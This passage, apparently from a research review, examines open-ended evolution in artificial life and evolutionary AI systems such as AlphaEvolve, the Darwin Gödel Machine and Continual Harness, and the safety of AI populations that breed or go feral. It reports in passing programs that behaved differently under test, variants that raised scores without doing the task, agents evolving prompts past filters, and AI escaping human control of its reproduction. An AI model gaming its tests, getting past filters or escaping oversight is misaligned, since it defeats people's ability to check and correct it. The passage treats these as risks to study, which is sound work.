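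Some genotypes last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues compare the real run with a "neutral shadow". Whenever a creature in the real run reproduces or dies, a randomly chosen creature in the shadow does the same. Mutation rates are the same in both, but survival in the shadow doesn't depend on how well adapted a genotype is. They then plot how long genotypes last in each run and find the age at which the two curves cross. A genotype older than this is more likely to have lasted because it was well adapted than by chance. The researchers count genotypes around this age as new activity.

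Under this test, evolution is unbounded if new activity continues and total activity keeps growing. Bedau and colleagues applied the test to the fossil record since the Cambrian period and to Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. The diversity of fossil families kept rising, while diversity in Echo levelled off at every setting. Echo still kept producing adaptations when mutation rates were moderate and interactions were frequent. Tierra's evolution was not unbounded either, according to Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had earlier found no long-term rise in Evita, a system related to Tierra but without parasites.

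The comparison flatters the biosphere, however. Bedau and colleagues used no neutral shadow for the fossils, reasoning that a family must have been well adapted to leave any. Recent rocks also yield more fossils than old ones. Standish adds that continental drift could explain much of the rise. If the number of species grows with area to the power 0.3, splitting one supercontinent into six separate and equal continents multiplies diversity by

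6 × (1/6)<sup>0.3</sup> = 6<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 3.5

without any change in how evolution works. He offers this only as a rough calculation.

A trivial model can also pass the test. In one of Maley's models, parasites with 32-bit genomes spread over a grid of hosts with fixed 32-bit patterns, and parasites that match a host better displace those that match it worse. Diversity grew and new activity continued, but mainly because the grid was still filling up when he stopped the run. Maley concluded that nobody would be satisfied with this as open-ended evolution. He also found that the test can miss real adaptation. In an arms race, a successful variant may soon lose its advantage and disappear, so it may not last as long as a neutral one.

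Subtracting the neutral shadow can change whether a system passes a test of open-endedness. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) studied a world in which agents eat one another and evolve traits such as speed and lifespan. They counted each value of a trait as a component. Over 20 runs of two million steps, total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. Once they subtracted the shadow's activity, no run passed. They judged the curves by eye, and suggest that the world might do better if they counted individuals or species as components. They also mention Geb, an artificial-life program that did show open-ended trends on such statistics.

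Bedau and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the statistics cannot directly register a new kind of component because someone has to choose the components beforehand. If the components in Tierra are genotypes, the first parasite counts no more than a trivially altered copy of the ancestor that lasts as long. *TerraLingua* (2026) raises the same problem with most definitions of open-endedness.

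### What a world needs

Taylor's 2015 paper takes a different approach and asks what a world must provide. His five requirements can be checked against Tierra. He makes the points about memory protection and the fixed processor himself, and the other verdicts rest mainly on Ray's results:

| Requirement | Tierra |
|---|---|
| Individuals robust enough to reproduce | Met, because the simulated computer stops programs from overwriting one another |
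| A medium that allows practically unlimited kinds of individual and interaction | Doubtful, because programs can do little except copy themselves and exploit or resist other programs |
| Parents that can have more complex offspring | Met in principle, but the processor that interprets the code cannot evolve |
| Mutations that often lead to other viable individuals | Largely met, because the language tolerates errors |
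| A continuing drive to change | Met for a time by parasites and resistant hosts |

Taylor claims that the five conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, but he does not test this. Testing it would be hard, because the clearest sign that a medium is rich enough is that evolution in it continues.

In 2018, Taylor also divided novelty into three kinds, according to how much an observer's description of the world has to change. Suppose simulated creatures start out slithering like snakes. A longer body is an exploratory novelty because only a number in the existing description changes. Legs are an expansive novelty because the description needs a new entry under its existing concept of moving over land. Flight is a transformational novelty because the description needs a new concept.

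In Tierra, a host with 79 instructions instead of 80 is clearly an exploratory novelty. The first parasite, which reproduced using another program's code, is harder to classify. It is transformational if the observer's description of the system includes only programs that copy themselves, but it could be exploratory if the description starts from Ray's rules, which let any program execute any other's code.

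Taylor argues that the usual Darwinian explanations cover only exploratory novelty. Arms races, changing environments and better ways of mutating help a population explore the possibilities its world already contains, but they do not add new ones. New possibilities depend on what individuals are made of and on the laws of their world. They can arise when a part has several properties, so that something selected for one use turns out to have another. They can also arise when parts combine into a whole that does something none of them can do alone. Joining amino acids in the right order can produce a protein that responds to light, whereas joining batteries end to end only gives a higher voltage. Most digital worlds have few parts that have several properties or that combine in this way.

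### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, define open-endedness in terms of an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict it. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's average error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both:

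- novel: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with *ℓ*(*t*, *T*′) > *ℓ*(*t*, *T*);
- learnable: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, *ℓ*(*t*′, *T*) < *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).

An observer who stops watching an open-ended system will find its later items ever harder to predict, while one who watches for longer will predict any given item better. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing new to learn. Repeatedly switching it to unrelated kinds of noise would keep it novel, but it still would not be open-ended, because watching earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next.

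Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from it. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow for systems that are open-ended over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world on tasks drawn from 25 billion possible variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

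Tierra's early history probably qualifies in this limited sense. Resistant hosts and hyper-parasites would have surprised an observer who had seen only the ancestor, but they would have been less surprising to one who had already seen parasites. Tierra later produced less that would surprise any observer.

The definition also admits pure drift, which Bedau's neutral shadow was designed to exclude. One example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step, depending on a coin toss. The best prediction of its future value is its present value, and the average squared error equals the number of steps ahead. The number is novel because the error grows from 10 for a prediction ten steps ahead to 100 for one a hundred steps ahead. An observer who waits five steps before predicting the value at step ten cuts the error from 10 to 5, so the number is also learnable. Hughes and colleagues let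 the observer choose which errors matter, so an observer could choose a measure that ignores such drift, but much of the judgement about what is interesting would then lie in that choice.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, would also be classified differently under these definitions. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. In Taylor's terms, a new strategy in a game with fixed rules would normally be exploratory. Many artificial-life researchers would probably not call AlphaGo open-ended, because it was improving at a single task. So whether digital evolution has stalled depends partly on which definition is used, although Tierra does not show unlimited novelty under any of them.

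### Why evolution stalls

The simplest explanation for stalling is a fixed environment. If individuals do not affect one another and the standard of success never changes, a population climbs to the nearest peak of fitness and stays there. Standish reports the common view that Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust what their simple environments offer. Giving programs in Avida calculations to perform made them more complex, which supports this view. But people have to supply the calculations, and any fixed list runs out.

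Interactions between individuals can keep changing what counts as success, as parasites did in Tierra, but only if the world allows enough kinds of interaction. Taylor notes that preventing programs from overwriting one another let evolution continue for much longer in Tierra than in Core War, an earlier game in which programs could destroy each other. But it also isolated the programs, which limited how they could interact.

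Digital evolution may also stall because its worlds offer no route to new kinds of individual. Some of the largest changes in life's history came when individuals joined to form a larger one, as cells did in animals. In most digital worlds, the designer decides what an individual is. Ray later tried to address both this limit and the poor environment by running a version of Tierra across the internet with multicellular programs. According to Standish, the programs stayed multicellular despite mutations but did not become more complex.

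Maley suggests a less discouraging explanation: every world has a limit, and small ones reach it quickly. Tierra's soup filled almost at once, while life on Earth still leaves most of the incoming sunlight unused and may be far from its limit. On this view, a fair comparison would cover only the period of growth. Such a limit would explain why diversity levels off, but not why the kinds of novelty run out, since a full world can still replace old types with new ones.

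### Attempts to keep it going

One response is to let the environment evolve with its inhabitants. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, does this with simulated agents and the terrain they cross. As Hughes and colleagues describe it, each agent has its own terrain, and the system makes small changes to the terrains to find ones that some agents handle much better than others. It occasionally moves agents to other terrains. An agent can learn a skill on one terrain that helps it on another, and so eventually cross terrain that agents trained directly on it never master. But POET can build only the terrains its coding scheme can describe, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to stall once its agents can cross them all.

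Recent results are mixed. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) studies patterns in a continuous cellular automaton that conserves the total amount of matter. In its basic version, diversity grew steadily throughout the runs. In a version with food, diversity rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. Dividing the activity statistics by the amount of matter reversed some of the comparisons between versions. In October 2026, *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* reported a similar problem with measurement, as one of its diversity measures stayed near its maximum even when a single type dominated the grid.

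*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) presents a model with a threshold beyond which complexity keeps growing. This was most likely when chance had a large influence, though smaller than that of the model's deterministic forces, and when there were enough resources to find and adopt improvements. The simulation stopped after 10,000 generations or when complexity reached 10,000, so "open-ended" here means that growth had not stopped by then. The term also refers here to growing complexity, which the other definitions distinguish from open-endedness.

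Another approach uses foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data, to judge what is interesting. A program that searches for anything new will find endless useless novelties, and for decades nobody could write a formula that separated these from the interesting ones. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models have acquired a sense of this difference by training on human writing. The same models can propose changes, so they can supply both variation and selection. In Voyager, for example, a language model plays the game Minecraft, sets itself new tasks and saves the skills that work so it can reuse them. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues described the evidence for such methods as early.

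Using a model as the judge may only replace one limit with another. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot keep producing output that is novel to an observer who has learned the patterns in that data. They suggest that a system could avoid this by testing its ideas against the world and learning from the results. *TerraLingua* avoids a built-in judge by giving a community of language-model agents no objective and letting them decide what to do. The designer no longer chooses an objective, but the agents still start with what they learned in training.

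### Are open-ended systems harder to keep safe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that achieving open-endedness would bring its own dangers. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and point out that it implies unpredictability, because a less predictable item is always still to come. If a system keeps making scientific discoveries, nobody can tell at the start whether a later one will be the recipe for a dangerous virus, so it is hard to know which risks to guard against.

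This is correct for someone who makes a prediction at the start and then stops watching. But under the definition, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given item. In the coin-toss example, the error a hundred steps ahead is 100, but the error one step ahead is always 1, however long the process has been running. An overseer who checks each item before allowing the next may therefore be no worse off after a year than on the first day. Unpredictable output isn't necessarily dangerous either. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but it could only place stones on a board. The argument is strongest for systems that produce items faster than anyone can check them and whose possible outputs include harmful ones.

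Sheth and colleagues also argue that a system cannot have high speed, high novelty and high safety all at once, so its users must limit one of them. In drug discovery they would accept slower and less novel results, and in games or art they would accept more risk. Careful checking plausibly takes time, especially when the results are unfamiliar. But Sheth and colleagues give examples rather than measurements, and better automated checking could ease the trade-off.

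They also say that open-ended systems lack a clear objective that would help people predict what the systems will do. But their own definition does not imply this. According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo meets the definition, and it had a clear objective, which was to win.

Their case is stronger on alignment, the match between a system's goals and those of its designers. If a system's goals can change as it evolves, a test it passed last month may be weak evidence about it now. Selection can also produce goals that differ from what it rewards. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, but people want sugar, and sex without children, for their own sake. Finally, several agents that each mean no harm can face incentives that lead them to harm others.

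These problems can arise without endless novelty. The Z80 programs that behaved differently during tests evolved in a world with a fixed list of tasks. A test result goes out of date if the system keeps changing afterwards. Open-endedness makes this worse by removing any point at which testing could stop.

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system would also no longer count as open-ended for people if its output became too complicated for them to learn from. This is worrying because people would then be least able to oversee it. Hughes and colleagues recognize this and want such systems to explain their discoveries well enough for people to keep up. They also say nobody yet knows how to steer an open-ended system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness.

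Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that current systems are too weak to do much harm, so safety work can wait until they pose concrete dangers. This objection rests on the systems' limited capabilities, so it becomes weaker as they improve, whether or not they are open-ended.

### Harm without endless novelty

A replicator can cause harm without open-ended evolution. It only needs to spread and use resources that others depend on. Tierra's simple parasites multiplied at their hosts' expense, although Tierra later stopped producing new kinds of program. Computer worms have done serious damage without evolving at all.

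Small evolutionary changes can make such a replicator harder to remove. Bacteria may need only a slight change to an existing protein to become resistant to one drug, which Taylor would class as exploratory novelty. A population of AI agents might need only a slightly different prompt to get past a particular filter. Such agents would also start with a language model's abilities, so they would not have to evolve what Tierra's programs never achieved.

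The record of stalling therefore offers only limited reassurance. It comes mostly from small, closed worlds, while agents on the internet would constantly meet new software, data and people. Taylor suggested in 2018 that access to online resources might enlarge the space of possibilities for evolving programs, and gave the example of trading agents that find and use new sources of data. Ray's experience with Tierra on the internet suggests that access alone may not be enough.

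Open-endedness would mainly affect how long a defence remains useful. If a replicator can vary in only a few ways, defenders can learn to recognize them all. If it keeps producing new kinds of variants, a defence that recognizes only known kinds will eventually miss one.

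## AI systems bred by repeated variation and selection

Most evolution in AI today happens inside search programs that engineers start, watch and stop. These programs work like the bus-timetable search, except that the changes come from a language model instead of a random-number generator. Hintze points out that the language model in such a system supplies the mutations but does not itself reproduce, whereas the models in his experiments did. The thing that evolves may be a program, a prompt, a set of weights or the software around a model.

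The typical loop has five steps:

1. Keep an archive of variants and their scores.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scores.
3. Give a language model the parent and some information about its performance, and ask for a changed version.
4. Test the changed version.
5. Add it to the archive or discard it, then return to step 2.

Variants in an archive don't have to be deleted, because storing them takes almost no resources. Selection then works mainly through step 2, by making some variants parents more often than others. The search can also return to an old variant that Tierra's reaper would have deleted long before.

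### Evolving programs with AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system draws a parent program from its archive, adds a few others as inspiration, and gives them all to a language model along with their scores. The model outputs replacements for specific pieces of code. The system makes these changes, runs the new program, and stores it with its score.

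The original version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones. The system runs new programs on easy tests first, so it can reject weak ones before a full test, which can take around 100 hours of computing.

An archive that kept only the best programs would soon fill with near-copies. AlphaEvolve avoids this by combining two older techniques. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, like the niches in the Z80 soup. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) says these kinds can be defined by traits such as program length and code complexity.

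For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than evolving the answer itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far. Early programs were therefore selected for making large improvements to poor answers, and later ones for making fine adjustments to good answers.

One result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes five rounds, and

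(48/49)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.90

so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. At Google, one evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models have thus slightly sped up the training of Gemini models, but Google's engineers chose the task and decided to use the result.

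To test whether evolution itself mattered, the researchers had the language model make many independent attempts from the same starting program instead of letting it build on earlier successes. This version did considerably worse on both problems they tried.

The user still has to decide what counts as success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the user's scoring function the "fitness function", and writing a good one can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and working out which rewards led to valid solutions.

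Anyone with enough computing power can now run a loop of variation and selection like AlphaEvolve's. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks and performed well with openly available models. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a version in which users specify how to measure performance.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

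Unlike AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses the programs it improves to write the next changes. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

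Each individual in the system is a coding agent, written in Python, that lets a language model edit files and run commands. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. An agent can rewrite its tools, its prompts and the way it organizes its work. The language model's weights stay fixed, as do the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing parents.

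A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, examines a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code to produce a child. The researchers assumed that agents better at programming are also better at rewriting themselves, so improvements could build on one another.

Children that can no longer edit code are discarded, because they could not produce offspring. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, about half the children passed this check. All those that passed joined the archive, even if they scored worse than their parents.

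### How the machine chooses parents

The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well but have few working children. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor rises steeply for scores around 50%, and the second falls with every working child. Three agents might compare as follows:

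| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent | 20% | 2 | 0.016 |
| A recent agent | 40% | 0 | 0.269 |
| The best agent so far | 50% | 4 | 0.100 |

The recent agent is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as the best agent. The first agent still has a small chance of becoming a parent, so the search can always return to an early branch.

An agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent. Because the set of tasks is fixed, the search has a clear end point, though Zhang and colleagues call it open-ended. They suggest that the tasks could evolve too, which would remove this limit.

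### What the machine achieved

Each run produced 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so comparisons within the experiment are more informative than the scores alone.

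The 38% is too high, however. It comes from a sample of 50 tasks, and the same agent solved only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the sample was probably not much easier. A likelier reason is that picking the highest of many noisy scores also picks good luck. Suppose 40 agents would each solve 30% of tasks in the long run, and chance affects each result independently. On 50 tasks, the standard deviation of an agent's score is

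√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

and the best of the 40 will on average score about 44%. Any loop that selects by test scores has this problem, which wastes reproduction on lucky variants and exaggerates progress.

The improvements were ordinary software engineering. Agents gained a tool for viewing selected lines and replacing a piece of text without overwriting the whole file. They also began to attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, much as the lineage that led to EQU in Avida included harmful steps.

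Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows a test of self-improvement in which agents still evolved, but the original agent made all the modifications. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Ordinary selection could therefore account for more than half of the improvement, and agents' growing skill at rewriting themselves for the rest. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably real. The researchers report no repeat runs on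 SWE-bench, where one run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

The last row is weaker evidence for archives than it appears. In that version, the newest working agent always became the next parent, even if it was worse than the one before. Removing the archive therefore also removed selection by score, and agents only had to remain able to edit code. The result shows that self-modification achieved very little with almost no selection. The version that always chose the best agent is a fairer test of whether it helps to keep weaker variants as possible parents. It scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench and 8 lower on Polyglot than the full system.

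Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. But when the researchers ran the agent evolved on Polyglot with each of two other models, it beat the starting agent by only 1.2 to 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvements as general across models, a claim that their SWE-bench results support much better than their Polyglot results.

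### Safeguards and successors

The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and could change only their own code. The researchers monitored the changes, kept a full record of every line of descent, and did not use the evolved agents for real work. They found no harmful behaviour. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so answers might have leaked into the agents' code, but the researchers inspected the changes and found no sign of this. But in a separate experiment on reducing hallucination, some variants raised their scores without doing the task.

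Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, the loop could make agents worse in that respect over many generations. They suggest adding safety to the selection criteria, or giving each agent an unchangeable part that can evaluate the rest of the agent and halt it.

Later systems changed how the loop chooses parents or what it can alter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents using a measure based on clades (an agent and all its descendants), because an agent's own score may be a poor guide to its descendants' performance. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite the procedure by which it modifies itself. This version keeps the archive and the process of exploring from it, although a fully self-modifying system could in principle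 change those too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this approach produced gains in several domains.

An agent that can rewrite how it modifies itself can evolve to become better at evolving. If it could also rewrite the test used to select agents, selection would favour agents that made the test easier. At least the test therefore needs to stay outside the agent's control for the scores to be meaningful.

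### Evolving prompts, merges and adapters

Prompts are among the easiest things to evolve because they are short and small changes to their wording rarely break them completely. AlphaEvolve can evolve prompts alongside programs. A language model writes instructions and background information for later prompts, and a second archive stores them. Without this feature, AlphaEvolve did worse at finding ways to multiply matrices. The instructions influence which changes the model proposes, so AlphaEvolve can alter its source of variation, though not its scoring function.

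Merging combines the weights of trained models that share the same structure. If *A<sub>i</sub>* and *B<sub>i</sub>* are the weights in layer *i* of two models, a simple merge is

*M<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>A<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *α<sub>i</sub>*)*B<sub>i</sub>*

An evolutionary search can then treat the proportions *α<sub>i</sub>* as the genome. For a model with 32 layers, the genome is 32 numbers instead of billions. The search builds the merged models, tests them, and makes new lists of proportions by altering or combining the best ones. In 2024, the company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to combine a Japanese language model with models trained in mathematics. The merged model solved mathematical problems in Japanese better than any of the original models.

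Adapters also reduce the number of values to search. Suppose a layer has a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. An adapter can leave these unchanged and add the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 × 8 and the other 8 × 4,096. The two grids contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the number of weights in the layer. A search can mutate those numbers directly or, more simply, look for the best blend of existing adapters. LoraHub, a method from 2023, searches for a blend and needs only a few examples of a new task to score each candidate.

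Merges and adapters avoid the meltdown that Hintze saw when mutated weights also had to encode the copying program. Separate software copies them, so a bad variant fails its test without damaging the copying program. Merging and blending also start from parts that already work. Rana and Singh agree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that adapters, merges and further-trained models should count as genetic material. This is reasonable when people build new models from the successful ones, as they often do.

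### Learning during one run

The systems described so far test variants and use the better ones as parents. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes an agent that changes itself without producing offspring. A harness is the software around a language model that gives the model instructions, tools and memory. The researchers tested their harness on the video games Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, which take many hours and require exploring, solving puzzles and fighting battles.

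The agent sees the screen and a simple text map of its surroundings, and plays by pressing buttons. At regular intervals, the same language model takes on a second role, the refiner. It reads the recent history, looks for failures such as walking in circles, and edits four things:

- the prompt, which holds the current instructions and strategy;
- the sub-agents, which are helpers for particular jobs such as battles;
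- the skills, which include reusable pieces of code;
- the memory, which stores facts and observations.

The game then continues from the same point with the edited harness. The agent can also make such edits itself while it plays.

The typical run on Emerald with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, reached all 31 milestones in the part of the game tested and cost about $130. A minimal harness without these features reached 98% of them for $215. The agent's routes were at first almost 50% longer than the best possible ones, but the difference soon fell below 10%.

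Weaker models gained less or did worse. The weakest, Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal harness but only 3% to 13% when it could revise itself. A likely explanation is that a weak model makes bad edits and then has to play with those edits in place.

In a follow-up test by Karten, also titled *Continual Harness*, the system scored 20.54% on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents have to discover the rules. The test cost $774. Another harness with the same language model completed slightly more levels, 70 against 64, but scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. Levels solved in fewer actions score higher, and Continual Harness kept its count low by reusing skills it had learned and saved, which produced 62% of its actions. Each game ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

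### Is this evolution?

Under Lewontin's conditions, one run of Continual Harness counts as individual learning rather than evolution, because it involves only one agent and no offspring. A new prompt replaces the old one without competing against it, and the refiner does not first test whether the edit helps.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows what can go wrong without such competition. An agent playing Pokémon Yellow Legacy deleted a working tool for using a menu, wrote a new one, and recorded in its memory that it should trust the new tool. It then called the tool in the wrong format and was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours. A search with an archive could have returned to the version before the change.

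One could instead treat the skills inside a harness as the population, since the agent uses some often and deletes others. But deletion is only culling unless useful skills also lead to more new skills than others do. In the Yellow Legacy run, a few navigation and battle components received most of the updates, but each update replaced the old version.

Evolution can begin when harnesses pass from one run to another. Karten and colleagues started new runs with the harness from a successful one. On Pokémon Red, agents that inherited a harness and kept revising it reached every milestone with fewer button presses than agents that started from nothing. The new agents inherited acquired traits, and choosing a successful run was a simple form of selection. Repeating the process with many competing harnesses would be evolution, with variation coming from what each agent learned.

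Other recent systems contain more of the necessary parts:

- *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that can keep some memories and skills for later sessions. It records every version and can undo changes.
- *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that tests each proposed harness before using it. The new version has to improve on current tasks without losing earlier abilities.
- Meta-Harness, according to *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026), keeps a growing archive and uses a coding agent to propose new versions.

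The second of these already selects, in a minimal way, between the current harness and one challenger. But testing a harness well is difficult. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) warns that an apparent gain may be a measurement error or may be limited to the tasks used to develop the change.

Learning and selection can also work without separate tests. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) presents ReHarness, which uses the outcome of each task to revise the notes it consulted for that task. On three benchmarks, it outperformed methods that optimize prompts. If many agents did this and people copied the most successful ones, ordinary use would provide the variation and the evidence for selection.

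Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness as a reason to assess AI systems for evolvability soon. Their concern is justified insofar as the harness produces lasting changes that later agents can inherit. But it does not create or select those agents, so the assessment would have to cover the people or software that do.

The systems differ in how much of the loop they can change, which affects how easily people can keep control of it. In all of them, people or separate software still control the copying:

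| System | What is inherited | Source of variation | What selects | Who or what copies | What the system can change about the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Program code | A language model's edits | The user's scoring function | The search program | The instructions for proposing changes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The parent agent's edits | Coding benchmarks and the parent-choice rule | The search program | How agents carry out changes |
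| Hyperagents | An agent's code, including its method of modification | The agent's edits | Tests and the parent-choice rule | The search program | The method of modification |
| Evolving prompts in AlphaEvolve | Instructions and background text | A language model's rewriting | Success at the user's task | The search program | The source of variation |
| Evolving merges | Proportions for combining models | Random changes and recombination | Tests that people choose | The search program | Nothing |
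| Evolving adapters | Small sets of weights, or proportions for blending them | Random changes and recombination | Tests that people choose | The search program | Nothing |
| Continual Harness, one run | Nothing, since there are no offspring | The agent's and refiner's edits | Nothing beyond the model's own judgement | Nobody | Its prompt, skills, memory and sub-agents |
| Continual Harness, across runs | The edited harness | Learning during earlier runs | Researchers' choice of a successful run | The researchers | The same, within each run |

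## The difference between breeding and selection without a breeder

People also decide when each of these systems starts and stops, much as a farmer decides which cows to breed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a breeder scenario, defined in their abstract (reproduced by The Living Library) as one in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people's control erodes. They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News, but they argue that AI is gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

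The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich draw a similar distinction in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) between domesticated and feral populations. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes and regains control of its own reproduction. Domestication comes in degrees. Many biologists regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal while completely controlling their reproduction.

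### Stopping the copying and choosing the winners

Both distinctions run two questions together: whether anyone can stop the copying, and whether anyone chooses what counts as success. Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario requires a yes to both. Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control of reproduction alone, but their case against the evolution of selfish AI rests mainly on selection being deliberate. The two answers can differ:

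| | People choose what counts as success | Nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can stop the copying | AlphaEvolve; Avida with rewarded logic operations | Tierra |
| Nobody can stop all of it | A downloadable model that users copy because it translates well | Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics |

Being able to stop the copying is different from doing the copying. Tierra's programs copied themselves, but Ray could stop them by switching off the computer. With a downloadable model, users make all the copies, but no user can delete everyone else's.

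Boudry and Friederich also recognize that an AI system that escaped human control might plan its own evolution and decide which new features to keep. Selection would then not be blind, even though the system would no longer be domesticated.

The criteria for success affect which traits evolve. In nature, a trait spreads if it helps its bearers reproduce, which often favours taking resources from others and resisting death. Breeders can select for the opposite traits. For example, a dog that attacks people usually has no more puppies, because its owner has it put down or keeps it from mating. People who control copying can also undo a mistake in the criteria.

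### When the test changes with the agent

Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system that is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, because its agents also improve their own ability to write code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people wrote the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and that no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He is right on both counts, so an agent that rewrites itself can still be part of a breeding programme.

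The criteria in newer systems are harder to classify. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge presented the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the test becomes harder as the agent improves. "We let the evaluation evolve alongside the agent," says the PhD student Alex Iacob in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) traces the name to a 1973 hypothesis by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who noticed that species do not evolve towards a fixed standard, because their rivals, predators and prey are evolving too. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues at the company Sakana AI take a similar approach in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026). They let models and their tasks evolve together in a single run, so nobody has to start a new one each time with new data or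 a new reward.

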